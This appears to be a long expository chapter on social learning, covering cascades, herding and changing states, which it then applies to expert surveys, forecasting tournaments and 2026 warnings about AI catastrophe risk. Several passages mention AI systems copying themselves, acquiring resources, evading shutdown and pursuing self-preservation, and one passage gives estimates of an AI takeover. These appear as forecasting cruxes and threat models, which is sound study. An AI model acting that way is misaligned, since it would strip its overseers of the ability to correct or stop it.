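Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, show that groupthink limits the speed of learning in any network where everyone can watch everyone else at least indirectly, even a sparse one where people have less opportunity to follow the same crowd. With bounded signals, the speed of learning is at most twice the log-likelihood ratio of the strongest possible signal. This bound holds for networks of any size and for people with any degree of patience.

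If signals are 90% accurate, the bound is 4.4, while a person alone learns at a speed of 0.51. A network of 1,000 people therefore learns more slowly than ten people who share their signals, and at least 99% of its evidence is wasted. If signals are 70% accurate, the bound is looser, about 19 times the speed of a person alone. Harel and colleagues' bound for the same signals is 3.9 times that speed, but it applies only if everyone sees everyone and nobody looks ahead.

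The proof again starts with copying. A person can copy a neighbour they watch, so they must learn at least as fast as that neighbour, and everyone in the network therefore learns at the same speed. Suppose that speed were above the bound. Choices would then supply evidence faster than anyone's private signals, and eventually no private signals could change anyone's choice. From then on, choices would carry no new information, so learning could not continue at that speed.

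A person whom nobody watches can learn faster than the limit. For example, a person at the centre of a star network who sees n - 1 people acting on their own signals learns at a speed proportional to n. But those n - 1 people learn no faster than they would alone, and Huang and colleagues prove that every finite network contains some people who learn no faster than the limit.

The bound concerns late periods, and Huang and colleagues could calculate early ones only in a simple case. When people in a line watch the person on either side and care only about the current period, they do worse in each of the first ten periods than five people who share signals. For more complicated networks and more patient people, nobody knows how soon the bound matters. Nor does anyone know whether two people who watch each other learn faster in the long run than one person alone. Still, the chance of error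 falls exponentially in all these cases, much faster than in a line where each person acts once and signals are normally distributed, because here everyone keeps receiving evidence of their own.

*The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) shows that the slowest learner's speed of learning stays below a bound that doesn't depend on the network's size. This holds whatever rules people follow, including rules of thumb or a planner's instructions, so the limit does not come from selfishness or clever reasoning. To avoid mistakes, people must nearly always make the choice that their neighbours' choices support, but to inform others they must sometimes act on their own contrary evidence.

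A planner can bring everyone close to Brandl's bound if the group is large enough. When everyone sees everyone, the planner has each person follow their own accumulated signals if these strongly favour one state, and otherwise copy the most popular choice of the previous period. Most people have strong evidence of their own in most periods, so the popular choice is very likely to be right. Letting neighbours see one another's signals as well as their choices also helps. The speed rational people can reach then depends on the largest number of neighbours anyone has, but still not on the size of the network.

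## When the truth itself changes

In the models so far, the seed stays good or bad forever. But a new pest may ruin a good seed, or an old pest may die out and make a bad seed worth planting. If the state can keep switching, asymptotic learning is usually impossible. With a 1% chance of a switch before each choice, even a farmer who knew the previous state would sometimes be wrong, unless their own plot was conclusive. Researchers therefore ask how often people are right in the long run and how quickly they notice a change.

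The usual proofs also rely mainly on the fact that, with a fixed state, the social belief is a martingale and so has to converge. Huang (2022), in *Action Volatility in a Changing World*, notes that it is no longer a martingale when the state can change, because old evidence becomes less informative about the current state. If there is a 1% chance of a switch each turn and nobody learns anything new, a social belief of 90% falls to 89.2% by the next farmer's turn and keeps drifting toward 50%.

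### A change that may not have happened

The possibility of a single change in the state can make a herd reverse its choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues retell an example from the original 1992 paper on cascades. Just before person 101 chooses, there is a 10% chance that a new coin toss decides the state, so the state changes with probability 0.05. The herd's choice reverses with probability above 0.0935, which is more than 87% higher than the probability that the state changes.

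These figures are for signals that are 90% accurate. By the hundredth person, a cascade has almost certainly begun. Suppose everyone is adopting.

1. The cascade is right with probability 0.940. The possible change lowers this to 0.896.
2. A bad signal now just outweighs the cascade, leaving a 48.8% chance that adopting is right. Person 101 therefore follows their own signal, and everyone can see what it was.
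3. If persons 101 and 102 both get bad signals, both reject and a cascade of rejections begins. This happens with probability 0.896 × 0.1² + 0.104 × 0.9², or 0.0935.

If people could see all earlier signals, the common choice would reverse only about 5% of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch called the extra swings *fads*. About half of all reversals happen when the state has not changed and the line had been wrong from the start. Only one reversal in ten leads away from the right choice. Once the line settles again, it is right 97.9% of the time, up from 94.0% before the possible change, because doubt led a few more people to reveal their signals.

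### Cascades that expire

In *Social learning in a changing world*, Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998) let the state switch with constant probability ε after every choice. They prove that every cascade then ends, even without new public information.

Suppose plots are 70% accurate, ε is 1%, and the first two farmers adopt. The social belief that the seed is good is 83.5% when the third farmer chooses, so the third adopts even if their own plot fails. Later farmers learn nothing from that adoption or from the next 25, which are also made regardless of the plots. The gap between the belief and 50% shrinks by 2% with each farmer. After these 26 adoptions, the belief is down to 69.8%, and the next farmer follows their own plot again. If it fails, that farmer rejects the seed and the belief returns to about 50%.

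When the state can change, a cascade becomes less reliable as it ages, so an onlooker should become less confident with each copied adoption. A cascade's age makes no difference if the state is fixed.

If signals have accuracy a, the longest possible cascade is

log(1 - 2a(1 - a)) / log(1 - 2ε),

rounded down. For 70% accurate plots, this is 26 farmers when ε is 1% and 272 when it is 0.1%. For 90% accurate plots and an ε of 1%, it is only nine, because stronger private evidence regains its influence sooner.

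If the state changes too fast, cascades never start. A farmer ignores a failed plot only if the social belief exceeds a, the accuracy of a plot. Suppose the belief is exactly a and the next plot does well. The new evidence divides the belief's distance from 50% by 1 - 2a(1 - a), and the chance ε that the state then switches multiplies it by 1 - 2ε. The belief ends up above a only if 1 - 2ε is larger than 1 - 2a(1 - a), which means ε is below a(1 - a). Moscarini and colleagues prove that below this limit a cascade on one of the choices is certain to start eventually, and that above it none ever does. The limit is 0.21 for 70% accurate plots and 0.09 for 90% accurate ones.

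When the probability ε that the state switches each period is between 1/4 and 3/4, no cascade can start, however accurate the signals are. A state that switches nearly every period is predictable, so people can fall into a cascade in which they alternate between the two choices regardless of their signals.

A safe option can bring back permanent cascades. Suppose farmers can also plant an old crop that is worth 0.8 whatever the state. At even odds, following a 70% accurate plot is worth 0.7, so everyone plants the old crop. As evidence goes stale, beliefs move towards 50%, where farmers still prefer the old crop, so the cascade persists.

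### Fads as excess switching

Huang uses almost the same model to ask how often choices change in the long run. Whenever ε is below a(1 - a), choices change less often than private signals but more often than the state. If the state changes once every 100 periods on average and signals are 80% accurate, signals change about every three periods. Choices change less often than that, but at least once every 44 periods on average.

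The limit is 44 because cascades are short. Outside a cascade, people follow their signals, and each person goes against the social belief with a probability of at least 32%, so on average at most about two people in a row agree with it before someone disagrees. Each agreement can start a cascade, but with these numbers no cascade lasts more than 19 periods.

Some of this switching might be brief back-and-forth when beliefs are near 50%. Huang therefore ran a simulation that left out changes in choice immediately following another change. With 75% accurate signals and a 5% chance that the state changes each period, choices still changed about 8,150 times in 100,000 periods, while the state changed about 5,100 times.

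Frequent changes in people's choices don't show that they are learning badly. People who see all past signals are at least as accurate as people who see only past choices, since those choices contain no further information. Yet when signals are 60% accurate and the state has a 1% chance of changing, people who see the signals change their choices about 50% more often, because cascades keep the other group's choices steady even when they are wrong. When signals are very accurate and the state changes nearly as often as signals are wrong, people who see all past signals change their choices less often than the other group, because they can dismiss a single misleading signal.

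### A consensus that lags behind

*Stationary social learning in a changing environment* (Lévy, Pęski and Vieille, 2024) measures success by people's average long-run payoff. In each period, a large new population chooses. Each person sees the choices of a few randomly sampled people from the previous period and can also get a private signal, possibly at a cost.

Suppose first that each farmer sees one earlier choice and has a free plot. The plot makes farmers more accurate than the people they see, but earlier choices are less reliable because the truth may have switched since. In the long run the two effects balance. The table shows this balance for the two kinds of plot from the fixed-state model.

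| Chance of a switch each season | Unbounded beliefs: share of farmers who are right | Bounded beliefs: share of farmers who are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.3% | 65.6% |
| 1% | 91.7% | 70.9% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 74.5% |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 75.0% |

As switches become rarer, both columns approach their limits for a fixed state, 100% and 75%. With unbounded beliefs, the error rate is roughly the square root of the chance of a switch, so making switches a hundred times rarer reduces errors only about tenfold. If plots that produce unbounded beliefs cost 0.01 each, farmers stop buying them when their confidence reaches 0.9, so the average payoff can't rise above 0.9, however rare switches are.

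Banerjee and Fudenberg (2004), cited by Lévy and colleagues, showed that people who sample two or more earlier choices all end up right if the state is fixed and the signals meet weak conditions, even if private beliefs are bounded. This result fails if the state can change at all.

Suppose plots are 70% accurate. Farmers copy when the two choices they see agree, and follow their own plots when the choices differ. If only a few farmers are adopting, their share grows by a factor of about 1.4 in a season when the seed is good and shrinks by a factor of about 0.6 when it is bad. One season of each multiplies the share by 0.84. Over many changes, adoption dies out, and rejection can die out the same way. The population then makes the same choice whether the seed is good or bad, so farmers can't learn anything about the seed from that choice and have no reason to copy it.

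Rational farmers must therefore sometimes follow their own plots even when the two choices they see agree. They do so only if copying is no more accurate than following the plot, so everyone is right 70% of the time. They would do equally well if they saw nobody's choice, however rarely the seed's quality changes.

With larger samples, Lévy and colleagues find that nearly everyone makes the same choice most of the time, as long as changes are rare. After a change, the old consensus persists for a while because hardly anyone sees a dissenter. Once a few people have switched, more people see mixed samples and consult their own evidence, and the new choice spreads quickly. How often people are right depends on how long the old consensus lasts after a change.

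More accurate signals can prolong this delay. They bring the population to a correct consensus so fast that too few dissenters remain to start the next change in behaviour. In calculations for samples of three, more accurate signals lower the average payoff over some range. When signals are very accurate, a farmer who sees two adoptions and one rejection should lean towards rejecting. The population reaches a new consensus quickly but leaves an old one slowly, so a mixed sample probably means that people have begun to abandon adoption. The minority was also the better guide in Callander and Hörner's model, but because some people were better informed.

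In an earlier version of the paper, Lévy, Pęski and Vieille (2022) also found that people can do better when their samples include older choices, because choices from different periods are less alike and a sample is therefore more likely to contain a dissenting choice. When changes are rare, a planner who told people when to use their own evidence could make nearly everyone right, so the failure comes from individual incentives.

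### Separating new information from old

When people share estimates instead of choices, stale information causes a different problem. *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2018) studies people who estimate a drifting number, such as the demand for a crop. Each person has a noisy signal of the current value and sees neighbours' estimates from the previous period. Those estimates can reveal at most the exact previous value, so the paper compares people's errors with those of someone who knew that value and also had their own signal.

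Suppose demand last season was 120, but everyone began that season with an outdated estimate of 100. Farmers with good signals gave their new information a weight of 0.6, and farmers with poorer signals gave it 0.3. In a large population, individual errors average out, so the first group's average estimate was 112 and the second's was 106. A farmer who knows the weights can use these two averages to solve for both the old estimate and last season's demand. To get the correct demand of 120, the farmer must give the first average a weight of 7/3 and the second a negative weight of −4/3.

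If everyone had good signals, the farmer would see only one average, 112. It could come from a demand of 120 and an old estimate of 100, or from 112 for both, and more neighbours of the same kind wouldn't help the farmer tell which.

Dasaratha and colleagues prove that in large random networks, everyone gets close to the benchmark if signals come in two levels of accuracy. If all signals are equally accurate, people can fall well short of it, at least when they see only the previous period's estimates. For example, suppose every signal has an error variance of 2, and the number keeps 90% of its value each period and then moves by a random amount with a variance of 1. In a very large network where everyone sees everyone, the variance of people's errors settles at about 0.82, compared with a benchmark of 0.67. Giving one person a much worse signal can therefore help everyone, including that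 person.

They also applied the model to the social networks of 43 Indian villages, where people had about 19 contacts on average. They used the real networks but computed people's estimates from the model. When the 8% of people without electricity were assigned much noisier signals, the median error among the others fell in the vast majority of villages. In networks of a few hundred people, small differences in accuracy bring much less benefit than the theorem suggests.

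All this requires people to know how their neighbours' estimates overlap. People who treat those estimates as independent never reach the benchmark, even in a huge network with many kinds of signal.

Simple rules can at least keep errors within limits. Acemoglu, Nedić and Ozdaglar, in *Convergence of Rule-of-Thumb Learning Rules in Social Networks*, study people who average their own new signal with their previous belief and their neighbours' beliefs. If the state is fixed, people should give new signals less and less weight as evidence accumulates. If the state keeps moving, beliefs formed that way fall further and further behind it, and a constant weight works better. Suppose signals have a standard deviation of 10 and the state moves by about 1 each period. With a constant weight of 0.1 on new signals, the typical error eventually stays below 4.5. The corresponding limits are 7.2 for a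 weight of 0.5, which lets in too much noise, and 10 for a weight of 0.01, which reacts too slowly.

### What carries over from a fixed state

The improvement principle still works when changes are rare. Copying one earlier person lowers accuracy by at most the probability that the state has switched since then. In a steady state, people can't keep becoming more accurate than those they observe, so the gain from adding a private signal can't exceed that small loss. If signals are free and private beliefs are unbounded, the gain would exceed the loss at any accuracy below 100% once changes are rare enough. Lévy and colleagues use this argument to show that accuracy approaches 100% as changes become rarer, for samples of any size.

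A weaker form of the overturning principle also holds when the truth changes. Huang shows that outside a cascade, one contrary choice is enough to change which option the social belief favours.

Finely graded choices can make up for weak signals when the state is fixed, but they help less when it can change. In an example by Lévy and colleagues, people can choose any point between two extremes and can buy conclusive evidence. If the state is fixed, they all buy it once and are right from then on. If the state can change, they copy one another with fading confidence as long as new evidence isn't worth its price, and they don't notice a change during that time.

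## What surveys and panels of experts on AI risk have found

Experts on AI catastrophe are in much the same position as the farmers. Each has some evidence of their own, most can see what others have concluded, and nobody yet knows the answer. Their estimates differ widely. According to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put it between 10% and 25%. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. People in the field call such an estimate a *p(doom)*, but some use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Survey respondents at least all answer the same question.

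### Different questions, different experts

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Some of the spread comes from the question's wording. One respondent put extinction below 10%, but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment and thought it might not be a bad outcome. Another counted only futures in which few or no human values survive.

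The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made up of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, who have proven records of accurate forecasting. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers from May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert saw a 2% chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progresses rapidly, the median was 10%.

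*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted in late 2025. For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy or privacy.

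*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports the widest gap. For this study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in 2023. The table compares the results.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% (median) |
| Rosenberg and colleagues' concerned group | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% (median) |
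| Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% (median) |
| Experts on the longitudinal panel | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% or 10%, with slow or rapid progress (medians) |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts | Catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities, without new precautions | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

Differences in wording don't fully explain why the estimates differ. The longitudinal panel's median expert gave a one-in-four chance that an AI-caused event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would happen by 2031, if one happens by 2050. Multiplying this by the 62% estimate for such an event by 2050 gives roughly 16%. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher figure for a mostly more demanding outcome, and for only one of 24 categories of risk. Their definition does include some harms other than deaths and financial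 losses, and a few very high answers raise a mean more than a median. But these experts also volunteered for a survey about AI risk and rated only their own specialities, where Saeri and colleagues suspect that people may be especially worried.

Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive also depend on who answers. The median summit attendee gave even odds that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it comes this century. The panel's date was later even though its definition left out physical work, and several summit attendees said that including physical work had pushed their own dates later. Most people who attend a summit on existential risk have already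 decided that the danger is worth working on.

### Months of argument, little movement

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, some as experts on a particular risk and others as superforecasters. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the top and bottom 5% and the seven people who answered zero. Rosenberg and colleagues report large disagreements between the experts and the superforecasters.

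By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall, and both much more accurate than educated members of the public. Their records therefore don't show a listener which side to trust, or give either group a reason to defer to the other. Both groups also underestimated AI progress, so a forecast they agreed on could still be wrong. Accuracy over three years also may not predict accuracy on questions about 2100.

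Rosenberg and colleagues ran their smaller study in April and May 2023 to find out why the two sides disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

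The sceptics' median probability of a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% on the log-odds scale. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. The debate may have caused little of even this small change, because many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments they had heard, and people chosen for extreme views tend to give slightly less extreme answers when asked again.

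The gap makes it hard to say what the 22 people believed as a group. The ordinary average of the two final medians is about 10%, while averaging them on the log-odds scale gives 1.7%.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement doesn't seem to have come from misunderstanding. Aumann's theorem predicts agreement only among people with the same priors, and these two groups started with different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

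The sceptics and the concerned group agreed more than you would expect from their headline figures, and much of their dispute was about timing. The median participant in each group gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

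The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The concerned group would worry less if the answer were no, and the sceptics would worry more if it were yes. But the answer to one of the top cruxes would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' estimates, so no single question they found will probably settle the disagreement by 2030.

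Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. It is reasonable to learn from peers who may have seen something new, but one person's change of mind can then lead others to change theirs.

### Asking the same people again

Saeri and colleagues used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and then answer again. They ran rounds in September, October and November 2025. Before the second and third rounds, they showed participants histograms of the previous ratings and the reasons people had given, without names. Anonymity removes most of the reputational motive for agreeing with others.

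Researchers use the method to build consensus, but Saeri and colleagues' main text and methods don't compare the spread of answers between rounds. The study therefore doesn't show whether contact brought these experts' views closer together. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so others could investigate this, but they would have to allow for the 58 people who didn't complete all three rounds. If people with unusual views were more likely to leave, the spread would narrow without anyone changing their mind. The later questionnaires also came filled in with each person's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

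The participants read one another's comments, and some replied with objections. They also had a common source, an AI-generated summary of the experts' comments, which appears above the comments themselves in an example of the feedback in the study's supplement. If the estimates converged, the way the summary presented the arguments could be part of the reason.

By the end, experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of the worst outcomes. They disagreed more about risks without historical precedents, such as AI with dangerous capabilities, than about those with precedents, such as cybercrime. They agreed more readily on who was exposed. When the median rating of a group's vulnerability to a risk was "extremely vulnerable", the answers met the study's standard for consensus 81% of the time. That standard required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median. Saeri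 and colleagues didn't apply it to severity, because the experts had given whole distributions for those questions.

The longitudinal panel offers a cleaner comparison over time, though of views on AI's importance rather than its danger. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell by about half.

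Both groups moved in the same direction, as they would if both had seen the same news about AI. They may also have read the published results of earlier waves. But individual answers moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. While 74% of people stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that. If strong, unambiguous news had driven the changes, far fewer people should have moved sharply downward. The two averages can also get closer while people within each group disagree as much as before.

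### Does knowing the arguments change minds?

Sceptical experts may not have encountered the arguments for concern about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Most of the people Field contacted had published at a leading AI conference, and about one in ten replied. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

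Only 21% of respondents knew much about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Those less familiar with the idea were more likely to think people overstate the risks. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

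The correlation was only -0.23, though, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in which Field took part. Field also had participants read a short passage, either on AI risk or from an ordinary news story about AI. Their beliefs barely changed, with no clear difference between the passages. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and ended at 0.12%, so unfamiliarity can't explain their position.

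### Whom forecasters listen to

Even if debate rarely changes experts' minds, they may still pick up one another's views less formally. A 2022 forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, warns of this for *AI timelines*, estimates of when AI will reach some advanced level. Its author suspects that most people who quote a timeline have not worked it out themselves, and that all the community's knowledge might come from about ten people. Redundancy neglect would then make everyone too confident, though this is a suspicion that the post doesn't measure.

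One reader replied with an example from 2018, when more than a dozen people told this reader that AI was about to reach a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them. Some of those trusted people had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. The dozen were right because they had copied a well-informed source, but the number of people repeating the prediction added no evidence to what Hassabis had said.

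Another reader warned that it can be hard for people to notice their own copying. Someone who hears a date along with technical reasons for it may believe the reasons persuaded them, when in fact they trusted the speaker. Speakers may also leave out the counterarguments.

In October 2022, 91 readers of two forums where people often discuss AI risk said whom they deferred to most on AI timelines. They most often named themselves and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. The survey's organizers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments, so the list contains fewer independent sources than names.

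The respondents were volunteers, and some may have been embarrassed to admit having no view of their own, but the organisers found more variety than they had expected. Even people who name themselves as the source of their view may be deferring. One forum user reported that what felt like a personal view drew heavily on figures from Cotra and Kokotajlo. These findings concern timelines, and the same pattern may not hold for risk. At the 2026 summit, people who expected AGI sooner also tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only 0.25.

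The summit drew a similar complaint. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort devoted to the risk of people using AI to seize power. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people with a shared outlook, recommended memos arguing for this priority by prominent members of the same circle, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had moved the memos up the reading list. Without a record of who read what and when, nobody can say how much the memos contributed to the agreement.

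At least one forecaster tries to avoid starting a cascade by publishing probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone. This helps readers in the same way that farmers who rely on their own plots help the farmers who decide after them.

### The letter and the warnings of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic. The letter gives no probability of catastrophe, so a signatory could put the risk at 1% or at 50%. Like other totals that count only one choice, the number of signatures doesn't show how many employees saw the letter and declined to sign.

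On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build AI could end in human extinction. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Hopkins's *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly agreed by the next day.

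The same day, Christiano, one of the people forecasters had deferred to in 2022, published a statement on joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) described a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In a November interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. A day later, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported his estimate of an actual takeover, about 10%. Both figures are Christiano's, although a reader who saw only the headlines could easily mistake them for two people's opinions. They are compatible, and together they imply that such an AI would take over about 30% of the time.

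### New evidence, old views or copying?

The warnings might mean that experts had learned something new. In his statement, Christiano attributes the change of view to the recent growth in AI capabilities and the continuing difficulty of alignment. Some signatories of the July letter also cite what they had seen at work. Matthew Rahtz of Google, after three years of evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace of progress a shock. Dawn Song of Meta pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities.

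In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert on the longitudinal panel expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Public results like these reach everyone, so ten experts who become more worried after seeing them haven't supplied ten new pieces of evidence.

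Alternatively, people may have revealed what they already thought. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 statement in which senior researchers called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They also quote two estimates by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years and, in April 2024, a risk of more than 50%. Scribner reports that in August 2026 Hinton gave 10% to 20% and called all such numbers wild guesses. Hinton's estimates don't show growing alarm, and the summit attendees' median was already 25% seven months before Coxon resigned. Employees may have kept quiet to protect their careers, and a letter with over a thousand names makes speaking out safer. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for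 coordination. This explanation fits Christiano less well, because he wrote about what he "now" believes.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) also gives an example of copying. Häggström wrote that the interview with Christiano had helped shorten his own timelines, and that Christiano's standing gave his words considerable weight. Häggström was partly deferring, but he had already started to revise his view the week before in response to recent events, and the interview contained arguments as well as numbers.

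The order of the September statements is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presented Christiano's statement as support for Coxon. But someone joining a board would normally plan the announcement more than a day ahead, and Christiano gives reasons that don't depend on Coxon's resignation. Two people can respond publicly to the same developments in the same week without either following the other.

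New evidence therefore seems the best explanation for Christiano, and a mixture of evidence and deference seems best for Häggström. For most of the 1,171 signatories, the public record has too little information to choose among the three explanations. Dated, confidential estimates from the same people before and after the warnings would help, because they would follow a different pattern under each explanation.

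| Explanation | Private estimates before the warnings | Private estimates afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Lower | Higher, whether or not people had heard the warnings |
| Disclosure | Already as high as the later public statements | Unchanged |
| Copying | Lower | Higher among people who had heard the warnings, and little changed among the rest |

The longitudinal panel could supply part of this. Its members answered the questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026, before both the letter and the warnings, and could answer them again. Comparing people who heard the warnings with people who didn't would be unreliable, because those who follow the subject closely are more likely both to hear the warnings and to see the underlying evidence. A better test would take people who hadn't yet read a particular statement and randomly assign them to see only the speaker's name and number,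 only the reasons, or neither. If the name and number alone changed people's answers as much as the reasons did, that would suggest deference.

Forecasters could also report what they would estimate on their own, what they estimate after taking other people's views into account, and whose views they used. For the letter, the time of each signature would show whether people signed in bursts after famous colleagues did, although a burst could also follow a new test result or an email from the organisers. The most useful data would come from confidential surveys of AI company staff, repeated over several years, but outsiders can't collect it.

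## How strong one expert's evidence about AI catastrophe can be

A group of experts that has settled on the wrong view of AI risk can still recover if one member gets strong enough evidence and the others see how that member responds. In the farmers' model, where people in a line see one another's choices but not their private signals, the line is certain to learn the truth only if those signals can be arbitrarily strong in either direction.

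In the AI case, the state is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. Private beliefs are bounded if no expert's private evidence could be more than some fixed number of times as likely in one state as in the other.

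### Disagreement measured as evidence

The sceptics in that study ended at a median of 0.12%, or odds of 1 to 832, and the concerned group at 20%, or 1 to 4. Evidence that moved a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would have to be about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Evidence that moved someone from 25% down to 1% would have to be 33 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming. A good result from a 70% accurate trial plot has a ratio of only 2.3, so a farmer would need seven in a row to reach 208, or a single test that was 99.5% accurate.

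Part of the gap comes from the definition. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%, and the ratio of the two groups' odds fell to 47.

The participants also estimated how various events before 2030 would change their minds. The table converts some of their answers into likelihood ratios. The ratios compare group medians, so they may not match any one person's view.

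| Event by 2030 | Group | Median before and after | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Sceptics | 0.1% to 1% | 10 for catastrophe |
| No such finding | Concerned | 25% to 22.8% | 1.1 against |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | Sceptics | 0.1% to 1.3% | 13 for |
| The same two events | Concerned | 25% to 17% | 1.6 against |
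| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a solution in principle | Concerned | 25% to 2% | 16 against |

None of these ratios comes near 208. The participants also thought the strongest evidence was unlikely to appear. The median sceptic gave the METR finding a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave the alignment solution 5%.

A consistent sceptic must think strong evidence of danger unlikely, because their current probability of catastrophe must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance to ever reaching 20%, while someone at 25% can give up to a 76% chance to falling to 1%. So if a sceptic expects never to see strong evidence of danger, that doesn't show it cannot exist.

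### Arguments, tests and quiet years

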